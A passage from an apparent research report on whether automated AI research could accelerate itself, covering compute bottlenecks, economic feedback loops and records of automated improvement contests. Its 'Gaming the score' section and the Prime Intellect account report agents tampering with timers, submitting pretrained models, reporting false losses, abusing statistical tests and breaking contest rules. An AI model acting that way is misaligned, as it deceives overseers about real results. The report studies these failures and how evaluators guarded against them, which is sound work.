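Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading of the same history. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best in large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. They had less reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount of computation, and such methods may exist. An AI with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for them, as academic laboratories with few chips already do to some extent.

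Patel and Han's experiments partly support this reading. None of their runs used more than 10^19 calculations, yet efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year, mostly through better data. That is slower than the threefold rate Ho and colleagues estimated for the field but well above zero, so the extreme model underestimates past progress. However, most of the data gains came from better selection from the same public web pages, and the gains from selection are limited.

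Forethought argues that scale dependence could make an explosion either less or more likely. Scale dependence lowers the estimate of past progress at a fixed scale, but it also makes the past a poorer guide to the future, because researchers may be able to find new algorithms at each new scale. An automated laboratory that started with runs of 10^32 calculations might find many algorithms that nobody could have recognised at 10^27.

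### What an automated researcher gains

Proxies save years of testing, but they don't replace the large run that turns discoveries into a better AI researcher. In the opening example, a company spends nine days on small tests, nine on a check at a tenth of full size and 90 on the final run, or 108 days in total. Making the small tests instant would shorten the cycle by only 8%. The company would gain more by using the saved time to test more ideas, so that each large run included more improvements.

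An automated researcher should be better at running small tests than a human team. If each test takes two hours and depends on the last result, a person can fit four into a working day, while an AI working around the clock can do twelve. During a nine-day test, both spend nearly all their time waiting. Choosing training data suits an AI especially well because, as Ryan Greenblatt suggested to Patel and Han, automated researchers could simply try many changes and measure the results.

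More tests also produce more false successes. Suppose an AI tries 1,000 changes, of which 20 are real improvements, and its test passes 80% of the real ones and 5% of the rest. It gets 16 real improvements and 49 false ones. A second round of tests leaves about 13 real and two or three false. An AI that has enough compute to repeat small runs can therefore remove most errors due to chance.

If a change works in small models but fails in large ones, repeating the small runs will produce the same misleading result. Deciding which results to trust then takes judgement, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor at it. An AI could learn from a company's records of past large runs, but there are few of these, and none covers a method that nobody has tried at that size. To test such a method, an automated researcher needs the same large runs as a human team and has to wait just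 as long for the results.

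## Experiment compute and other inputs that may already set the pace

Sceptics argue that experiments of every size, not just large runs, have to wait for compute. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 50 experiments a week and its researchers propose 60, so the backlog grows by ten a week. If AI multiplies the number of researchers by 100, they propose 6,000 experiments a week, but the chips still run only 50.

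This limits progress only if thinking is a poor substitute for experimental results, and sceptics have good reasons to believe it is. Nobody has a theory that reliably predicts which changes will improve a large model, so researchers have to try them. Much of the past gain in efficiency appeared only at large scale, which small tests predict least reliably. On a fixed number of chips, AI systems doing research also leave less computing power for the experiments they need. If all this is right, Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI is close to the truth.

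### What laboratories spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The estimate is based on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research costs spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI spread them over two years, so it counted $2 billion for 2024. It added the two categories together because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research.

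*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares about a year of spending at OpenAI with about a year at each of two smaller Chinese companies, which had disclosed their spending when they sold shares to the public.

| Company | Spending on research and development computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
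| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because it depends on one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu estimate at $5 million to $51 million.

Companies spent the rest of the money not only on experiments but also on generating synthetic training data and training models they never released. The shares also measure spending rather than computation. A dollar spent on experiments usually pays for fewer calculations than a dollar spent on a final run, because chips sit idle more often between experiments.

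Companies evidently think experiments are worth spending a lot of money on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing a model. But the split between chips and salaries describes laboratories with today's number of researchers, and we can't tell from it alone what a hundred times as many would achieve.

### A hundred times the labour on the same chips

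That depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which was applied to tasks in the discussion of partial automation. Here it measures how much a company changes its mix of labour and computing power when their relative price changes. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power and the company then uses 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

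Economists often assume that σ stays the same whatever the mix. Research effort, F, is then

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is the computing power for research, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. The table gives both inputs equal weight, holds the chips fixed and multiplies the labour by 100.

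| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 30 | none |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson discusses a σ of 0.83. At that value, even an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

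A σ low enough to cap research at 30 times its original pace prevents self-sustaining acceleration but still allows a very large gain within a year. In the earlier worked example, a fixed number of people needed four months for the first doubling of efficiency and twice as long for each one after that. At 30 times the pace, the first doubling takes four days and the next three take 8, 16 and 32. Progress slows from the start, but six doublings fit into the first year, so efficiency rises 64-fold instead of fourfold. This calculation leaves out the time for training runs and assumes that research reaches the ceiling at once.

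In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when AI that can fully replace human researchers would produce lasting acceleration with a fixed supply of chips. Their conditions, in this report's terms, are as follows.

- If σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, must be above 1, just as in the equation without experiments.
- If σ is exactly 1, r × (1−γ) must be above 1. When computing power has a weight of one half, r has to be above 2.
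- If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as research advances.

Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could already produce accelerating growth without AI. So a value of σ just below 1 is enough to prevent an explosion in the long run, although the ceiling may be too far away to matter for years.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

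When Davidson wrote, Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how strongly insight and experiments depend on each other in AI research. Whitfill and Wu later estimated this from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year.

They estimated σ from its definition. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade, so they measured how far the companies changed their mix of the two in response. They took staff numbers from a business database and computing prices from the cost of renting chips. For wages, they used the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where these existed, and otherwise job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

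Whitfill and Wu ran the calculation two ways. The first treats computing power itself as the input to research and gives a σ of 2.58. In the table's terms, a hundred times the labour would then yield about 35 times the research effort. The second counts the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model and gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

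The two versions disagree because the largest models grew along with the supply of chips. If a laboratory has enough computing power for ten full-size experiments, and its computing power and largest model both grow tenfold, it can still run only ten. Computing became cheap per calculation, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it could substitute for researchers. But the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, so by that measure the same shift in spending suggests that the companies couldn't do without computing.

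Both estimates have serious weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, even though they wanted to measure the effect of that number. They acknowledge that the result "could be badly wrong". Using the wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

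The companies may also have bought chips for reasons unrelated to price. They discovered during this decade that larger models work better, and would probably have bought far more computing power even if researchers had become cheaper. In that case, purchases driven by this discovery would be wrongly counted in the first version as a willingness to replace people with chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to separate the two effects by using local wages for skilled workers, which the companies do not control, and got similar results.

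They also describe their other checks as reassuring, but the first version's result is less secure than they suggest. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, σ fell to 1.49, with so much uncertainty that it could easily be below 1. When they calculated chip prices differently, σ fell to 0.89, which makes labour and computing power weak complements. In practice, 0.89 differs little from 1, since with equal weights the ceiling would be more than 300-fold. The second version's estimate of σ stayed close to zero or below it in every check.

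Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The first has better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer. It changed the answer completely, which is a reason to doubt the first version but doesn't validate the second. The choice between them depends on how often researchers can avoid testing an idea near full size.

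### The case for running the experiment

Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that more analysis of such records will not settle the question. They use their own attempts to estimate r for language models to illustrate the problem.

One attempt measured research effort by the number of published papers, and its central estimate was above 1. But counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which pass information around a layer of the network and owe much to research on image recognition.

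Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's staff numbers and computing spending from 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, spending on computing about 3.7-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Computing made up roughly two thirds of research spending, and in a competitive market an input's share of spending indicates its weight in production. With the inputs weighted this way, research effort grew by 1.66 doublings a year and efficiency by 1.59, so r is about 0.96. This estimate leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on.

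Neither number accounts for a fixed supply of chips. If σ is 1 and compute has a weight of two thirds, r falls to a third of its value when AI multiplies only labour. The 0.96 becomes 0.32, and all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall below 1. Even the r of 1.2 from the earlier examples would become 0.4. A mild dependence on chips therefore makes a large difference to whether growth accelerates, even though it puts no ceiling on research effort.

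Ho and Whitfill propose to measure how much research progress depends on compute by giving researchers randomly chosen budgets of it and comparing how much each group discovers. Random assignment would remove a problem in the company records, where the most successful laboratories also attract the most chips and the best people. Ho and Whitfill would also test whether methods that work in small runs work in large ones, and measure how much progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms.

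They don't expect this to settle everything, partly because a test at the largest scale needs as many chips as a leading laboratory uses to train a model. A commenter on the essay doubted that experiments would add much to existing research on machine learning, and preferred to study the tasks that AI would have to take over and how fast AI is overcoming obstacles such as the need for many human examples. That would help to forecast when automation arrives, but not how much a fully automated laboratory would gain from it. A randomised trial would give a better estimate of that gain, at least over the range of budgets it covers. Hiring a hundred times as many researchers for the trial would be hard, but an AI company could now approximate this by giving some teams many more AI agents.

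### Getting more from the same chips

Proponents reply that a laboratory that can't run as many experiments as it wants will choose them more carefully. Suppose it runs 50 experiments a week and one in ten leads to an improvement. If better judgement raises this to five in ten, the laboratory gets 25 improvements a week instead of five. Better choices can't raise the number more than tenfold, because the success rate can't exceed 100%, but the researchers might also look for larger improvements or design smaller tests.

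Companies that follow the leaders already replace experiments with knowledge from others. Denain and Wu explain that these companies can read publications, hear rumours, study a competitor's model or simply learn that something is possible. They should therefore spend a larger share of their computing on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai spends about the same share as OpenAI. This supports the idea that good information reduces the computing needed for experiments. But followers get that information from experiments that other companies ran, and an automated laboratory at the frontier would have no leader to learn from.

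Better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. Forethought points out that they have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. If efficiency doubles, an experiment that needed 1,000 chips for a week needs only 500, and the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips.

This works only if the experiments don't have to keep up with the best model. Once the company uses the same gain to train a more capable model, an experiment that comes close to the new model again needs 1,000 chips for a week. The company can still run more experiments at the old level of capability, but, as Whitfill and Wu explain, better algorithms do not increase the number of near-frontier experiments.

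Automated research could still avoid waiting for compute by learning more from small runs. A laboratory that relies on runs at a thousandth of full size can do ten times as many as one that needs runs at a hundredth. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI would be no better than people at extrapolating from small runs. If AI steadily improved at this, the number of useful experiments would grow even with a fixed supply of chips, and even their second version would not imply a fixed ceiling. That improvement would have to come from understanding why some methods fail at scale.

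Greenblatt's point that AI research has not depended on a narrow balance of inputs is also relevant to σ. If labour and computing power were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck as their ratio changed by orders of magnitude. When a commenter made this argument to Davidson, he found it "pretty compelling" and concluded that σ in the simple formula should be above 0.83, which implies a ceiling above 30.

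He also rightly thought the argument weaker if the input that matters is experiments near the frontier, since their supply has changed much less. Another difficulty is that the number of chips per researcher rose in the past, whereas automation would sharply reduce it. The constant-elasticity formula treats the two directions alike, but in practice it may be easier to find a use for spare chips than for spare researchers.

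AI progress does not always need a larger final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* concludes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5. Total computing power, including experiments, was probably higher, since OpenAI's projected spending on research and development computing rose to about $9 billion in 2025. The example therefore does not show that a company can make progress with a fixed supply of chips.

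### Data, power and the slowest component

Thorstad makes a general version of the sceptics' case in his critique of the singularity hypothesis. An AI system's growth depends on many components, and one essential component that improves slowly holds back the whole system, however fast the others improve. Removing that bottleneck exposes the next. So it isn't enough for proponents to show that AI can speed up most of the work.

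Thorstad's argument is a good warning against forecasting from whichever part is improving fastest, but it doesn't establish how far growth can go before the slowest part stops it. In the table, inputs count as complements at a σ of either 0.5 or 0.83, but the ceilings on acceleration are 2-fold and 32-fold. The argument applies in both cases, yet a 32-fold acceleration could transform AI within a year.

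Training data may be the slowest component. Cunningham and colleagues think that a lack of high-quality data could hold back capability even if algorithms keep improving. They also cite research by Anson Ho and others, who argue that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more from the data they have. A method that learns as much from half the text in effect doubles the supply. If such methods keep arriving, data would not become a bottleneck.

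Ho and Whitfill would consider a software explosion less likely if past progress came mostly from better data rather than better algorithms, as Patel and Han's small-scale results suggest. An AI can invent a new algorithm by thinking and testing, but it may not be able to produce records of real work in medicine or engineering that way, because somebody has to do the work first.

Shortages of electricity and capital limit how many chips a company can add, but they would not stop a software loop that runs on chips it already owns. They matter more if the sceptics are right that experiment compute sets the pace, because a laboratory could then speed up only by adding chips. Spending is already so high that this may become difficult. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and faster growth in the supply of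 computing power would require dramatic economic changes.

### When AI pays for its own chips

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed number of chips, but better AI can help pay for more of them. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a condition for this loop to explode. Every dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar in output, which can then be reinvested. In this loop, growth produces more chips, much as it produced more people in Kremer's model of farming societies.

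Cunningham and colleagues calculate how the economic loop adds to the software loop. They assume that a company's yearly purchases of chips and data rise in proportion to its revenue. As an invented example, suppose the software loop alone has a strength of 0.6, so it would die out.

- If 1% more capability raises revenue by 0.4%, and 1% more training chips and data raise capability by 0.7%, revenue spent on training adds 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.
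- Revenue also pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, who find better algorithms. Suppose this adds another 0.2.

The total is 1.08, which is above the threshold. If experiments are scarce, the 0.6 falls, but each additional chip for experiments becomes more valuable, which strengthens the part of the loop that runs through buying chips. The bottleneck that sceptics point to may therefore shift the feedback from software to investment rather than remove it.

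Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek built a model of the whole economy with these loops, in which research in one sector can also make research in others more productive. In a simple simulation that they fitted to trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. That condition matters a great deal because Jones and Tonetti's weak links are the tasks that AI takes over last.

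Forethought divides the hardware part into two loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which it helps make more of them. It gives the chip-design loop about a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration on its own and the chip-production loop about 80%, compared with about 50% for software. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. The order is plausible because building a second chip factory does not require a harder idea than building the first.

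Loops through hardware are slower than a software loop, as Cunningham and colleagues also expect. A company can install a better algorithm on chips it already has. To grow through hardware, it has to sell its product, order chips and wait for them, put up buildings and connect the power. If chip factories are full, somebody has to build a new one first. In Burtsev's formula for delays, a lead can grow by at most a factor of R per delay period. If R is 2 but it takes three years to turn revenue into working chips, the lead takes at least three years to double. A software loop with an R of 1.5 and a six-month delay could double its lead in about 10 months.

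A single company's computing power can grow faster than the industry's. Investors can pay for chips before the revenue arrives, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The leading developers can also outbid other users, since most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to their frontier work. Once they hold most of the chips, however, their supply can grow only as fast as the factories' output.

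### From scarcity today to scarcity after automation

The importance of chips today does not establish that they would set the pace after automation. Suppose that 1% more researchers and 1% more chips would each now add 0.5% to research effort. This is consistent with every value of σ above zero in the earlier table, because it describes only the starting point. Different values of σ imply different levels of research effort once AI has multiplied the labour by 100.

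| σ | Effect of 1% more labour today | Effect after a 100-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.83 | 0.5% | 0.28% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.91% |

If labour and computing power are strong complements, chips would become even more of a bottleneck than they are now, and almost nothing else would matter. If they are good substitutes, chips would matter less. Sceptics therefore need evidence that thought remains a poor substitute for experiments even when it is a hundred times as plentiful. Today's spending and long queues for chips don't establish this, and the best evidence for it is an estimate that its own creators say could be badly wrong.

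Proponents rely on an equation in which r > 1 is enough for acceleration. It leaves out experiments, so they can use it only if σ is above 1, and the evidence for that is no stronger. While the evidence is this poor, the middle case of σ = 1 is a reasonable guide. In that case, if computing power has a weight of two thirds, 100 times the labour makes research about 4.6 times as fast, which would be a large change for any laboratory. But for the acceleration to sustain itself with a fixed supply of chips, r would have to be above 3.

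## What automated improvement loops have done so far

Several small research loops already run for days with little or no human help between rounds. They are much simpler than an AI laboratory, but their records show whether gains grew, stayed level or faded as the loops went on.

The best-known early example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days by repeatedly playing against itself and learning from the results. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had learned from a large collection of human games and used features of the game that programmers had prepared. AlphaGo Zero used neither and had a much simpler design, as Yudkowsky notes in MIRI's reply to Chollet.

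AlphaGo Zero's training loop had real feedback, because every improvement gave the program a stronger opponent and better games to learn from. But only its play improved. People had chosen its learning method, which stayed the same throughout, and skill at Go does not help design a better one. The program's strength rose steeply at first and then levelled off, as it eventually had to, because nothing can beat perfect play. Yudkowsky did not consider AlphaGo Zero a self-improving AI in his sense, but cited it to show how fast a machine's ability can rise even without that kind of self-improvement.

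### Systems that improve code

AlphaEvolve, a Google system from 2025, works on the tools used in AI research. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a piece of code, a computer runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, cite two of its results. AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel in Gemini's training, a small program that does one of the heavy calculations on the chips, by 23%. It also found a better way to schedule computing jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power.

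Both results feed back into AlphaEvolve, because it runs on Gemini, but the feedback is weak. If the kernel takes up a tenth of training time, making it 23% faster shortens training by less than 2%. If computing has a weight of two thirds, an extra 0.7% of computing power adds about 0.5% to research effort. The gains would compound only if these savings helped AlphaEvolve find even larger savings in the next round.

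The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, has a more direct form of feedback. It is a programming agent that rewrites its own code and tests the new versions on programming tasks, so a better version should also be better at rewriting itself. It changes the instructions, tools and memory around a language model (its harness) but not the model itself, which limits how far the loop can go. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all of them improve a system against a fixed, external measure of quality, and that systems that also change the measure are rare.

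TTT-Discover, one of two projects from early 2026 that continued this work, adjusts the language model's own parameters while it works on a problem. It improved a kernel used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, by more than 15% over the best human versions. The engineers who set the task thought its strategy was similar to those of the best human entrants but better executed. The improver changes in this loop, but such changes usually last only while it works on one problem.

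In March, Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve the training code of a small language model for about two days. The agent tried about 700 changes, each with a training run of roughly five minutes, and kept about 20. Together, these cut the time needed to reach the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%. The 700 runs add up to about 58 hours, so training must have taken nearly all of the time, even at this tiny scale. Karpathy considered the improvements real but not groundbreaking. Most were adjustments to settings, and none made the agent itself more capable.

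Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times as fast.

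The company warns against reading the 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The comparison between models is more informative, and it shows a very large advance in less than a year. But every model starts from the same slow code, and Anthropic built the better models by its usual methods, so the comparison does not show successive rounds of one loop.

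Anthropic has also tried an automated loop on a more open question, whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude agents, which designed all their own experiments, closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

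### The race to train a small model

The best public record of such work is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that began in May 2024. Contestants race to train a 124-million-parameter language model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on eight H100 chips. The fastest training code becomes the starting point for the next attempt. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026 and had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

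METR rated how hard each idea would have been to find. Shallow and moderately difficult ideas, such as switching to a newly released software library, together made training about 21 times as fast. The deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. One of them was Muon, a new rule for updating a model's parameters. It cut training time by about a fifth, and developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

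Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR considered none of the four ideas deep, although one of the agents found that the code had been silently ignoring a setting for months. Two of the other records improved the time by only about 1%. Many recent human records are just as modest, so METR does not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people. It also doesn't know how closely people directed the agents or how many attempts failed.

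Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week experiment by the company, which builds tools for automated research. Two agents, one running on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5, competed in a version of the contest that fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of time. They made about 10,000 training runs, and the Claude agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

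The agents depended heavily on other people's ideas. They were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, they could not improve on the starting code. Claude's best result used a human-designed variant of Muon that it found only after people restarted it. The company's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents but sometimes to restart them or stop them from breaking the rules. Claude also repeatedly said it had run out of options, and once sat idle for two and a half hours until somebody told it to continue.

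Prime Intellect repeated the contest in August with 18 models and no internet access. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs, each on eight chips and some lasting more than a week. All started from code that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human claim was 2,600. The table compares progress on the first day with average progress after it, using results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

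| Model | Final number of steps | Length of run (days) | Steps saved on day 1 | Steps saved per later day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 280 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 245 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 165 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 110 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 6.1 | 130 | 23 |

In all five runs, progress slowed after the first day. The drop is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the one that was ahead after 24 hours. But Fable's pace fell to about an eighth of its first-day rate, which is far too large a drop for that selection to explain.

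The gains faded even though the agents were improving how they did research. They wrote programs to launch and compare experiments, built small simulations to test ideas with less compute, and measured how much results varied by chance. The best agents also returned to ideas that had failed earlier, since a change that is useless in one version of the code may help in another. Fable, for example, saved 31 steps late in its run by re-testing an idea. This feedback from earlier work to later work did not make up for the shrinking supply of improvements, and no run produced a fundamentally new method.

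### How far $10,000 goes

In July 2026, METR (2026) compared how much progress agents and people make in the speedrun on the same budget. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the person on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

METR first had to estimate what human progress costs. Two leading contestants recalled spending 142 hours on six records that cut the training time by 9.8% in total. METR combined such recollections with an AI model's estimates for all the other records, and estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500. This cost hardly changed as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so the same effort kept producing similar percentage gains. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

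METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, and 32 chips, to improve the record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when METR re-ran their code. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Most of the gains came early, and further spending produced smaller and smaller gains.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's, leaving improvements of 0.5% and 0.9%. Those would have cost about $1,250 and $2,250 in human labour. METR thinks its agents could have been much cheaper, because experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs and many were probably unnecessary. The two contestants had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing for all their records. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them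 said. Sceptics believe compute is the bottleneck at large laboratories, where a single experiment can cost more than this whole contest.

The horizons are rough estimates. If 1% of human progress costs $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also tested agents working alone, so the study does not show how much they could help a person. The study did not include Fable 5, which saved more than twice as many steps as Opus 4.8 in Prime Intellect's contest, though in a much longer run.

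The starting code also helps explain why Anthropic's task gives such a different impression from the speedrun. Claude made Anthropic's code 52 times as fast, but nobody had tried very hard to optimise it beforehand. People had already spent well over a thousand hours on the speedrun code that METR used.

### Apples within reach

Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, explain this pattern by comparing research to picking apples. A robot picks faster and more cheaply than a person, but it can only reach the lower branches. It may find low apples that people have missed, even on a tree they have been picking for years. Once those are gone, running the robot again achieves almost nothing.

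Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach. Let x_A and x_H be the money spent on agents and people, and r_A and r_H the rates at which that money finds apples. The share left on the tree is then

h × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

where the first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose the tree has 100 apples and the agent can reach 20. Let r_A be 2 and r_H be 0.1, with spending measured in thousands of dollars.

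| Spending | Apples picked by the agent alone | Apples picked by a person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 17 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 20 | 18 |
| $5,000 | 20 | 39 |
| $10,000 | 20 | 63 |

The agent and people are level at about $2,200, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. But a company that can use both should switch to people sooner, at about $780, when another dollar buys equal progress from either. By then the agent has picked about 16 apples, which would have cost about $1,720 in human labour, so the company has saved $940. After that, people remove the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as they always did, so the agent gives research a one-time gain rather than a permanent increase in speed.

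METR's 2024 tests showed the first part of this pattern, with AI agents doing better than human experts on AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, and the experts doing better than the best agent when the limit was eight hours. The model is too simple in other respects. It leaves out new ideas from people, which can put more improvements within an agent's reach, as happened when Prime Intellect's agents adopted human variants of Muon. The best agents in METR's July study also didn't stop improving completely. Each doubling of their budget brought a roughly similar gain until they had spent several thousand dollars, so progress became expensive before it ended.

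Growth in the model can also accelerate on its own if the apples make the next robot taller. Suppose every extra centimetre of reach exposes three apples, and every apple adds 0.4 centimetres to the next generation's reach. Each centimetre then leads to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 more, and growth accelerates. With only two apples per centimetre, the product is 0.8 and growth dies out. This product is again the loop strength, but here it depends on how many discoveries lie just beyond the agent's current reach. An AI could therefore advance quickly where discoveries are dense and then stall where they are sparse.

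Nobody has measured how many easy-to-find improvements there are in each area of AI development. Cunningham and Shetty guess that there are relatively few in pretraining, where testing a change takes a long time and a lot of money. They expect many more in the design of prompts and harnesses, where an agent can test changes cheaply.

### Gaming the score

An automated loop keeps whatever raises its score, whether or not the change is useful. This wasn't a problem for AlphaGo Zero, because the only goal was to win by the rules of Go. In the speedrun, time is a proxy for a goal that is harder to define, which is to find a training method that would also be useful elsewhere.

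In early versions of METR's test, agents tried to interfere with the timer, supply a model that was already trained, and report a false loss. METR then moved the timer and the loss calculation into files that the agents could not edit, and checked that each model started untrained. Prime Intellect's earlier agents had abused its statistical test by choosing how many results to count. Prime Intellect now requires eight runs with fixed random starting points, and a margin that luck alone would clear about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that submits 300 useless changes still has about a one in four chance of getting at least one accepted.

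Other tricks stay within the rules. GPT-5.5 sped up the end of training by no longer updating a large part of the model once its loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Opus 4.8 kept training past the planned end and stopped as soon as the loss reached the target. Each trick saved about half a percent, but the maintainer rejected both because they fitted this one target too closely. Karpathy's agent counted a change of random seed as an improvement, though the seed determines only the chance elements of a run. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, Fable 5 set the best result and also gamed the rules.

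The maintainer caught tricks that had passed every automatic check. Without a reviewer like this, a loop would carry them into the next round, and later changes would build on them. An AI judge could do some of the reviewing, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Chen and colleagues rank scoring methods by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and observe that systems improve themselves most where scoring is most reliable.

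### From contests to laboratories

The agents in these contests got results unusually quickly and knew exactly what they were trying to improve. With runs of about 85 seconds, a single machine can complete up to 1,000 a day, whereas a company whose training runs take 90 days can complete four a year. If gains fade even with these advantages, they will probably also fade on research questions with slow and ambiguous results, unless many more improvements remain to be found there.

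Some of a laboratory's work, such as writing kernels or making finished models run more efficiently, resembles the contests. Automated loops could do much of this work, and AlphaEvolve has found worthwhile savings even in code that experts maintain. The rest of the laboratory's work would then limit its overall speed. Methods from small contests may also fail in large models, although Muon did not.

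Muon also shows how a contest result can feed back into the models that do the improving. A person invented it for the speedrun, a company used it to train Kimi K2, and two later Kimi models were among those that Prime Intellect asked to improve on Muon. People moved the idea from each step to the next, over almost two years.

The largest gains in these records came when people replaced one model with a newer one. Newer Claude models raised the speed-up on Anthropic's task from 3-fold to 52-fold, while a single agent that kept working improved more and more slowly. Whether AI research is speeding itself up therefore depends on how much each generation of models helps to build the next, which none of these contests measured.

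## How strong the feedback in AI research is today

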